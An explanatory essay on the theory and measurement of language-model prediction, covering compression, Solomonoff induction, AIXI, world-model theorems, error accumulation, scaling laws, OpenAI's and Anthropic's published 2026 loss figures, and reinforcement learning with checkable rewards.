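Pachocki relies on the equivalence of prediction and compression, which is close to exact. If a predictor gives a symbol probability *p*, the best code based on its predictions uses −log₂ *p* bits for that symbol. Suppose a weather station reports one word a day, and its predictor gives "sunny" probability 1/2 and "cloudy" and "rainy" 1/4 each. The station can send 0 for sunny, 10 for cloudy and 11 for rainy. These codes are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, as the formula requires, and average 1.5 bits a day.

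Now suppose the station moves to a place where half the days are rainy and only a quarter are sunny. The old code would average 1.75 bits there, while a code designed for the new climate would average 1.5. The extra quarter of a bit comes from predicting badly, and it equals the amount by which the predictor's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Any training that lowers the loss therefore shortens the average code length by the same amount.

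Real probabilities are rarely as neat as 1/2 and 1/4, so compressors use arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first symbol a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, then divides that slice in the same way for the next symbol. A probable message ends up with a wide slice, so a few binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. "Sunny, rainy" gets a slice 1/8 wide, which takes three bits.

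Delétang and colleagues applied this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. So a text predictor can also pick up regularities in images and sound. But these figures exclude the model's size. Llama 2, a smaller model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, but with its parameters included, the result was 14 times larger than the original file.

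Turning a compressor back into a predictor is harder. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the two are interchangeable, to within two bits per message, if the compressor keeps messages in alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. For other compressors this fails if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. If they do, some data is easy to compress as a whole but unpredictable in the order it arrives. For example, a file might consist of a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor that sees the whole file can store just the key, but a predictor that reads from left to right reaches the scrambled string first and can only guess.

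### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff's predictor treats every program that makes predictions as a hypothesis. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. The predictor's probability for some data is the weighted sum of the programs' probabilities:

$$S(x_{1:n}) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x_{1:n})$$

For example, suppose there are only two programs. One treats each digit as a coin flip and is 5 bits long, and the other alternates 0 and 1 and is 10 bits long (both lengths are invented). The coin program is 5 bits shorter, so it starts with 32 times the weight. If the data alternates 0 and 1, the coin program gives each digit probability 1/2 and loses half its weight every time, while the alternating program keeps all of its weight. The two weights are equal after five digits, and after 15 the alternating program's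 weight is 1,024 times the coin program's. Solomonoff's method applies this weighting to all programs at once.

Delétang and colleagues derive its main guarantee in a few lines. The sum *S* is at least as large as any single term in it, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 q(x_{1:n}) + \ell(q)$$

The left side is the ideal predictor's total loss, and the right side is the total loss of any program *q* plus that program's length. If the best program for some stream of data is 10,000 bits long, the ideal predictor's total loss over the stream is at most 10,000 bits more than that program's, even though the predictor isn't told which program is best. After a million symbols, the difference is at most a hundredth of a bit per symbol.

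Solomonoff also proved a limit on how far his method's probabilities can be from the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the expected squared error, summed over all predictions, is bounded by the complexity of the true source, which is the length of the shortest program that generates its probabilities. Because this total is finite however long the data continues, the errors must shrink towards zero.

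Nobody can run this predictor. Computing *S* requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the next symbol and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a computer can approach a standard version of the predictor through a series of estimates. But the computer can't determine how close each estimate is. The predictor also has no training stage. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that it is an ideal for what a language model does with the text in front of it, and can't describe how the model should learn from a large data set beforehand.

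*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the guarantee holds for a predictor that is only close to ideal. A network that minimises its loss on a huge mixture of tasks approaches a weighted average of the best predictors for those tasks. This resembles Solomonoff's method with fewer hypotheses. Li and Teng prove that if the network's expected loss is within η bits of the ideal, its extra error averaged over all tasks is at most proportional to η. However, the extra error on a task that makes up a fraction *w* of the mixture can be as large as η/*w*.

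Suppose an opening occurs in one text in a million. A network could guess at random on the 10,000 yes-or-no predictions that follow it, and its expected loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits. Those predictions would all be useless to someone whose task always began with that opening. A network with a very low average loss can therefore still fail completely at something rare. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that trained networks distribute their errors this badly.

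### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor watches data arrive and does nothing. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are again programs, weighted by length, but these predict observations and rewards from the agent's actions. AIXI considers every possible plan up to some time *m*, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward:

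$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_m \mid h_t, \pi\,\right]$$

Here π is a plan, *r* a reward, *h* the history so far, and ξ the weighted mixture of programs.

AIXI, a theoretical model of general intelligence, gets most of its knowledge from prediction, but its reward comes from outside the agent. Suppose two AIXI agents have the same history and the same mixture ξ of possible environments, and one is rewarded for curing patients while the other is rewarded for infecting them. They would predict the same effects for every treatment but choose opposite treatments.

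Searching for a good plan is also separate from prediction. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 actions. A perfect predictor could predict the outcome of any of them, but the system would still have to search for a good one. Similarly, it is easy to predict whether a proof checker will accept a given proof, but it can be extremely hard to find a proof that it accepts. This is why LeCun's design has an actor and a critic as well as a world model. Even in theory, prediction supplies knowledge but not goals or a way to search for actions.

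Language models blur this separation because they train on text that people wrote while pursuing goals. To predict the next line of a mathematician's proof, a model has to reproduce some of what the mathematician found by searching. It can learn goals and search methods, but only those of the people who wrote the text. A perfect predictor of human text would also predict human mistakes. Given the title of an unsolved problem, it would probably produce a failed attempt at a solution, since that is what people mostly write.

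AIXI is even further from practical use than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can approximate AIXI, although one can approximate a version that is nearly as good. AIXI's guarantees also stop holding when the world contains other AIXI agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses cover only worlds that programs can approximate, which excludes any world containing another AIXI. This gap is serious because a general AI would have to deal with other intelligent agents.

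### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in a simplified kind of world, a general agent must represent its surroundings internally. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that an agent could instead keep looking at its surroundings, because the world is its own best model.

Richens and colleagues assume a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent must be fairly competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth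 *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

They then show how to extract the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to learn this number by watching the robot. The observer gives the robot a goal that involves pushing the door ten times. If the robot's first move is left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If its first move is right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The first move therefore shows which outcome the robot considers more likely.

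When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a good robot moves right. When *r* is 7, "more than 7" has only a 38% chance, so the robot moves left. The observer can infer from the switch at 7 out of 10 that the probability is around 0.7. The observer can reconstruct a complete model of how the world responds to actions by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

Longer goals force the robot to be more accurate. With ten pushes, a switch at 7 fits any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 fits only those from about 0.69 to 0.70, so a robot with a rougher idea of the door would sometimes bet on the wrong side. The theorem limits the error of the reconstructed probability $\hat{P}$ to

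$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be accurate to within 0.065 at depth 1,001.

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a model of how likely each action is to work. A robot whose goal is to open a door immediately needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but it would make the same choice whether pushing worked 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

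They also tested a version of the method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. The second extension is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed mattered, because an agent can eventually reach a state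 by wandering at random.

One can object that the goals in the proof are almost quiz questions about probabilities. The theorem wouldn't apply to a robot that cooked and drove well but was bad at betting on sticky doors. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would work equally well. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it for tasks like cooking.

Above all, the theorem does not establish how the agent must learn its model. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so the agent could have learned by predicting video, by earning rewards or by copying experts. The result therefore supports LeCun's view that general AI needs a world model, but not his claim that machines must acquire it through predictive learning. (A different theorem gives conditions under which a JEPA recovers the world's underlying variables.) Silver could cite Richens's theorem too, since an agent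 that became general through reward alone would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues still think the theorem favours designs that learn a model explicitly, because a general agent has to learn one anyway. They also point out that an agent that contains a model need not use it to plan.

### Whether errors must accumulate

LeCun has a mathematical argument of his own against language models, which write one token at a time. In slides for a talk at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), he pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If each token has probability *e* of leaving that part, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

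$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token in a language model's answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of containing no errors. Yann LeCun concluded from this kind of calculation that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

| Error rate per token | Chance that 500 tokens are faultless | Chance that 5,000 tokens are faultless |
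|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 61% |

The arithmetic is right. Making errors ten times rarer only allows answers to be ten times longer for the same chance of being correct. But the formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it, and that an answer can never recover from an error.

Suppose instead that a model gets 95% of its 500-token answers completely right. In the other 5%, it misunderstands the question and gets 100 tokens wrong in each answer. It still makes errors on 1% of tokens, but the chance of a faultless answer is 95%, compared with 0.7% if errors were independent.

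Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real errors do cluster like this. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. A mistake on one of these key tokens can send everything after it in the wrong direction, while most other mistakes are harmless. They propose separate error rates for *k* key tokens and the rest:

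$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

This formula alone doesn't give language models better odds than LeCun's. In a 500-token answer, the 9% that are key tokens would number 45. If those 45 accounted for all the errors and the overall error rate stayed at 1%, each would have an 11% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of a faultless answer would be 0.5%, slightly worse than LeCun's figure. The formula gives better odds only if there are fewer errors in total, or if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number does grow more slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together, and they call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation".

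Noticing and correcting errors makes a much bigger difference. Suppose again that each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, but the 500-token answer is divided into ten parts of 50 tokens. Each part has a 61% chance of containing no errors. If the model can check each part reliably and rewrite it until it is right, it needs about 1.65 attempts per part on average, or about 830 tokens for the whole answer. A 5,000-token answer takes about 8,300. The number of tokens generated therefore grows in proportion to the answer's length, whereas without checks the chance of an error-free answer shrinks exponentially.

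The result then depends on how good the checks are. A programmer's tests or a proof checker can catch many errors. Without such a check, a model can answer several times and take the majority answer. In one study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Repeated answers don't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then tends to go wrong in the same way.

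The accumulation of errors that LeCun described does occur. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured it in text generated by earlier language models and found that their prediction loss did not reveal it. How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that code tolerates errors better than poetry because most lines of code depend mainly on nearby lines, whereas one early mistake can spoil a whole poem.

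However, the argument has failed to establish a hard limit. The long proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 would be nearly impossible if errors were independent, permanent and anywhere near 1% per token. LeCun could reply that training models to check their own reasoning is the major redesign he asked for. But in his slides he described a system that would plan its whole answer in an abstract form before putting it into words, and reasoning models still write one token at a time.

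### Watching and acting

Solomonoff's guarantee applies to data that arrives regardless of what the predictor does. An agent influences its own data, and if it has learned only by watching others, it can badly misjudge what its actions will achieve. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on many recordings that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

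In the recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, so the model learns that opening a box leads to a prize with probability 1. This prediction is always correct for the expert. The expert opens each box half the time, so when the model has to choose for itself, it picks one at random, say box 1. If it applies the same prediction to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the real probability is 1/2.

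Statisticians write do(*a*) for an action that someone imposes from outside, as opposed to one they merely observe. In that notation,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's location caused that choice, but the location did not cause the model's choice, so the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is. More recordings wouldn't help, because they would all show the same perfect correlation between the expert's choice and the prize's location.

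The mistake also affects behaviour over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent imitated an expert who usually chose the best one. When it took its own past choices as evidence, it kept repeating them, and in two of three runs it mostly played a bad machine. When it learned only from the payouts, it tried several machines and had mostly settled on the best one by the end of each run.

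Language models face the same problem, since they predict from text that includes their own earlier words. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers have usually seen the menu, so a model that writes this as a guess may continue as if the writer had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act during training and then having an expert reveal what they would have done. Reinforcement learning also helps, because the model sees the results of its own actions.

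But text has an advantage over the recordings of the boxes because it describes many interventions and often the reasons for them. In a clinical trial, researchers assign a drug at random, so the patients who get it are no sicker or healthier on average than those who don't, and then publish what the drug did. Repair manuals, recipes and records of software bugs also describe what happened when somebody changed something. A model that had read about people opening boxes without knowing where the prize was would learn that guessers win half the time. If it could infer from the context that it was guessing too, it would predict correctly. Ortega and colleagues accept the general point that the delusion disappears when the observations reveal whatever the expert knew.

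This reply shows that a passive learner can acquire causal knowledge, but only about interventions that somebody has tried and described. People rarely record details such as exactly how hard they gripped a wet glass. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a model can have the lowest possible loss and still be completely wrong about an action that never occurs in its training data. If the action occurs once in 1,000 times and an agent then takes it every time, an average error of 0.001 bits in training can become an error of one bit. Planning makes this worse, because an agent looking for the best predicted result will favour actions whose results its model overestimates.

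Suwandi also proves a more encouraging result, an upper bound on an agent's error in estimating the value of a plan. The bound is the chance that the plan leads into situations the training data barely covered, plus a term that shrinks as the model's excess loss falls. An agent can therefore plan well with a model that is wrong about much of the world, provided its plans keep to the parts the data covered well.

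## Measurements of prediction loss and of what reward training adds

Suwandi's bound gets tighter as a model's loss falls, so it matters how far loss can fall in practice. Researchers have measured this since 2020. AI companies had long kept such figures for their own models secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026. Prediction improved quickly during 2026, but some of the largest gains in ability came earlier, from reward training, while loss was hardly changing.

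### Scaling laws and the supposed plateau

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and looked for a pattern in their losses. They found a power law. If *C* is the computing power that goes into training and $C_0$ is a constant, then

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power (2^20). The pattern held over a huge range of sizes, which was good news for companies with a lot of money, but each improvement took far more computing power than the one before.

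In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, they estimated

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of its avoidable loss was the 0.251 that came from having too little data. Chinchilla was trained with about the same amount of computation, but it had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. It also did better than Gopher on most tests.

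The floor is hard to estimate. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to DeepMind's data in 2024, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which would leave future models much less room to reduce their loss. Both laws also describe one way of training, and a better algorithm or cleaner data can lower the whole curve. Neither law predicts when that will happen or what a model will be able to do at a given loss.

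By late 2024 many researchers thought pretraining was levelling off. Tenfold increases in scale had become very expensive, and companies had already used most of the good text on the web. That December, Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, seemed to confirm this view. It did worse at mathematics than smaller models with more reward training, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. Raschka disagreed, maintaining throughout that pretraining was still improving and had only become "boring" compared with reasoning models.

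### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, partly to propose loss as a common measure that companies could use to limit the pace of AI development. OpenAI had tested its models, before any reward training, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that Pachocki did not name but credited with new results in mathematics. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives more exact values for several of the later models.

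Because these losses use natural logarithms, e^(−L) converts them into an average probability for the token that actually came next. (This is the geometric mean: multiply the probabilities for all *N* tokens and take the *N*th root.)

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.42 |
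| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 0.47 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.48 |

Because probabilities multiply along a text, the rise from 0.40 to 0.47 over nearly four years adds up to a large improvement. Over a typical 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the real code about three million times (e^15) the probability that GPT-4 gives it. Much of code is punctuation and repetition that GPT-4 already predicted well, so the improvement must come largely from the harder tokens, such as the name of the right function to call or the condition that ends a loop.

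Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Companies can't readily compare their losses because each uses different test data. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for this particular code, so nobody can tell how much improvement remains. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits testing the models on a fairly small amount of text. Pachocki also discusses losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to an average probability of about one half. According to Aubard, he presents these as an extrapolation and doesn't know which abilities models would have at that level.

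The flat stretch in the middle of the table is also uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If an old tokenizer splits a word into two tokens with a loss of 0.5 each, and a new one keeps it whole with a loss of 1.0, the model predicts the word equally well but its average loss per token doubles. The actual effect would have been far smaller, but longer tokens could have hidden a little progress after GPT-4.

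### Why loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. On the first line, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a rate four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the new rate, OpenAI's unreleased model would be about three months from a loss of 0.69, though less than a year of data is a poor basis for projection.

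Better training methods are an obvious possible cause. At Anthropic they seem to have mattered more than computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms. Whether the same is true at OpenAI is unclear. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from methods and how much from bigger training runs.

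AI may have found some of those better methods itself, since by 2026 it was writing much of the companies' code. The timing is consistent with this, but also with a more ordinary explanation. Commenting on the METR analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, similarly. In gw's account, OpenAI then had computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

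Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. A company that had improved steadily at that rate would have reached the same point without any acceleration, which is consistent with the idea that OpenAI was only catching up. If it was, its loss should soon start falling more slowly, but there is no sign of that yet in its unreleased model.

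Anthropic's losses are a useful check, because a general cause such as AI help with research should affect both companies. Kaplan (2026) published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to the values 机器之心 lists, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration, because an unreleased model appears on the chart earlier than it would have at release.

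So Anthropic's loss may have started falling about twice as fast, far less than seven times. METR's researchers also see a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic. According to Techkoll, they suggest the difference between the companies is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Catching up therefore probably explains a good part of OpenAI's acceleration, but this doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from AI help at both companies.

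The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. One possibility is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, checked this using models whose parameters anyone can download. He reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that models that predicted code well also predicted web pages and other texts well, and that his main results hardly changed with the kind of text. OpenAI's models could still be different, but a measurement artefact now looks like the weakest of the four explanations.

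### Gains in ability without lower loss

Comparing loss with what models can do requires a measure of ability across many tasks. The research group Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for every benchmark and an ability for every model by finding the values that best fit all the test results together, so models can be compared even if they weren't tested on exactly the same benchmarks. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

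Anthropic calculates its own version of this index, and Kaplan set those scores against both companies' losses. These are the values that 机器之心 gives:

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
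| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

(Losses are comparable only within each company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public gets them, so a gap of three points between the companies means little.)

From GPT-4o to o3, prediction loss was practically unchanged, but the score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. There was a smaller gain of the same kind from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

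Kaplan, who helped make loss the standard measure of progress in 2020, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Ivanov illustrates the lack of an upper bound with an extreme case in a footnote. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite loss on ordinary text, but it could still be brilliant at everything that doesn't need a Z.

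The lower bound isn't strict either, since a less accurate model can have the lower loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose model A answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 90 right, and always gives its answer a probability of 99.99%. Its ten confident mistakes bring its loss to 0.92. Model B gets only 80 right but always gives its answer a probability of 70%, and its loss is lower, at 0.53. Large differences in loss between language models probably reflect differences in knowledge, but small ones may reflect little more than differences in confidence.

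Ivanov estimated how much progress came without lower prediction loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and fitted their index scores to that loss and the release date. Among models whose base models had equal loss, later ones scored higher by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress happened without any improvement in prediction. The release date stands in for everything else that improved over time, so the estimate includes the choice of worked examples and longer reasoning as well as reward training. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading companies.

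The reverse puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index started rising faster. In a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation: models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens. Loss measures only single-token prediction. Benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs, so both kinds of improvement raise its score.

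For example, a model that multiplies 4,738 by 6,291 without writing out any steps can usually estimate the first digits, but it tends to get the middle ones wrong because they depend on all the partial products and carries. A model that writes out the partial products, adds them and checks the sum can get every digit right with ordinary predictions at each step. METR hypothesizes that OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of many tokens in 2024 and 2025, and that single-token prediction contributed more in 2026, so the scores could keep rising at a similar rate throughout. This fits the table above well, but so would other explanations in which one source of progress slowed as another sped up. An index built from benchmarks could also miss a real acceleration if the new abilities were in work that few benchmarks cover, such as finding original proofs.

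Reward training may also have caused the sudden changes in the index. *Epoch AI's AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one of them to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's trend stayed straight until late 2025 and then steepened by about the same factor. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later, and that the more popular explanation, help from AI coding agents, isn't needed. The two causes are hard to separate because the data are sparse and coding agents became useful around the same time.

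### How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works

The method behind these gains needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Take the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24, and nobody has to write out how to find it. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model, which has already been through pretraining, writes several separate attempts at the question, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
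2. A program compares each final answer with 24. It gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0. For a programming task it would run tests, and for a formal proof it would run a proof checker.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group.
4. It changes the model's parameters so that every token in the better attempts becomes a little more likely in that context, and every token in the worse ones a little less likely.

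In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the comparison for attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Perhaps the two correct attempts split 360 into prime factors (2³ × 3² × 5) and multiplied 4 × 3 × 2, while the other six tried to list all the divisors and missed some. The model will then factorise slightly more often. Any detours in the correct attempts also become more likely, because the checker doesn't distinguish useful steps from pointless ones. It takes thousands of problems for training to strengthen helpful habits, such as checking a sum or abandoning a bad approach, more than unhelpful ones.

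When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. This is why pretraining comes first, just as AlphaProof had to start from human proofs.

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained further using only rewards, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. It also learned to write much longer solutions, because those earned more reward.

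### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A rise from 15.6% to 71.0% could mean that the model learned new mathematics, or that it learned to do consistently what it could already do occasionally. To find out which, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

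$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance at each of 80 problems and no chance at 20 others. After reward training it has a 90% chance at 60 of them and none at the other 40. (These numbers are invented.)

| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 8% | 80% |
| After reward training | 54% | 60% |

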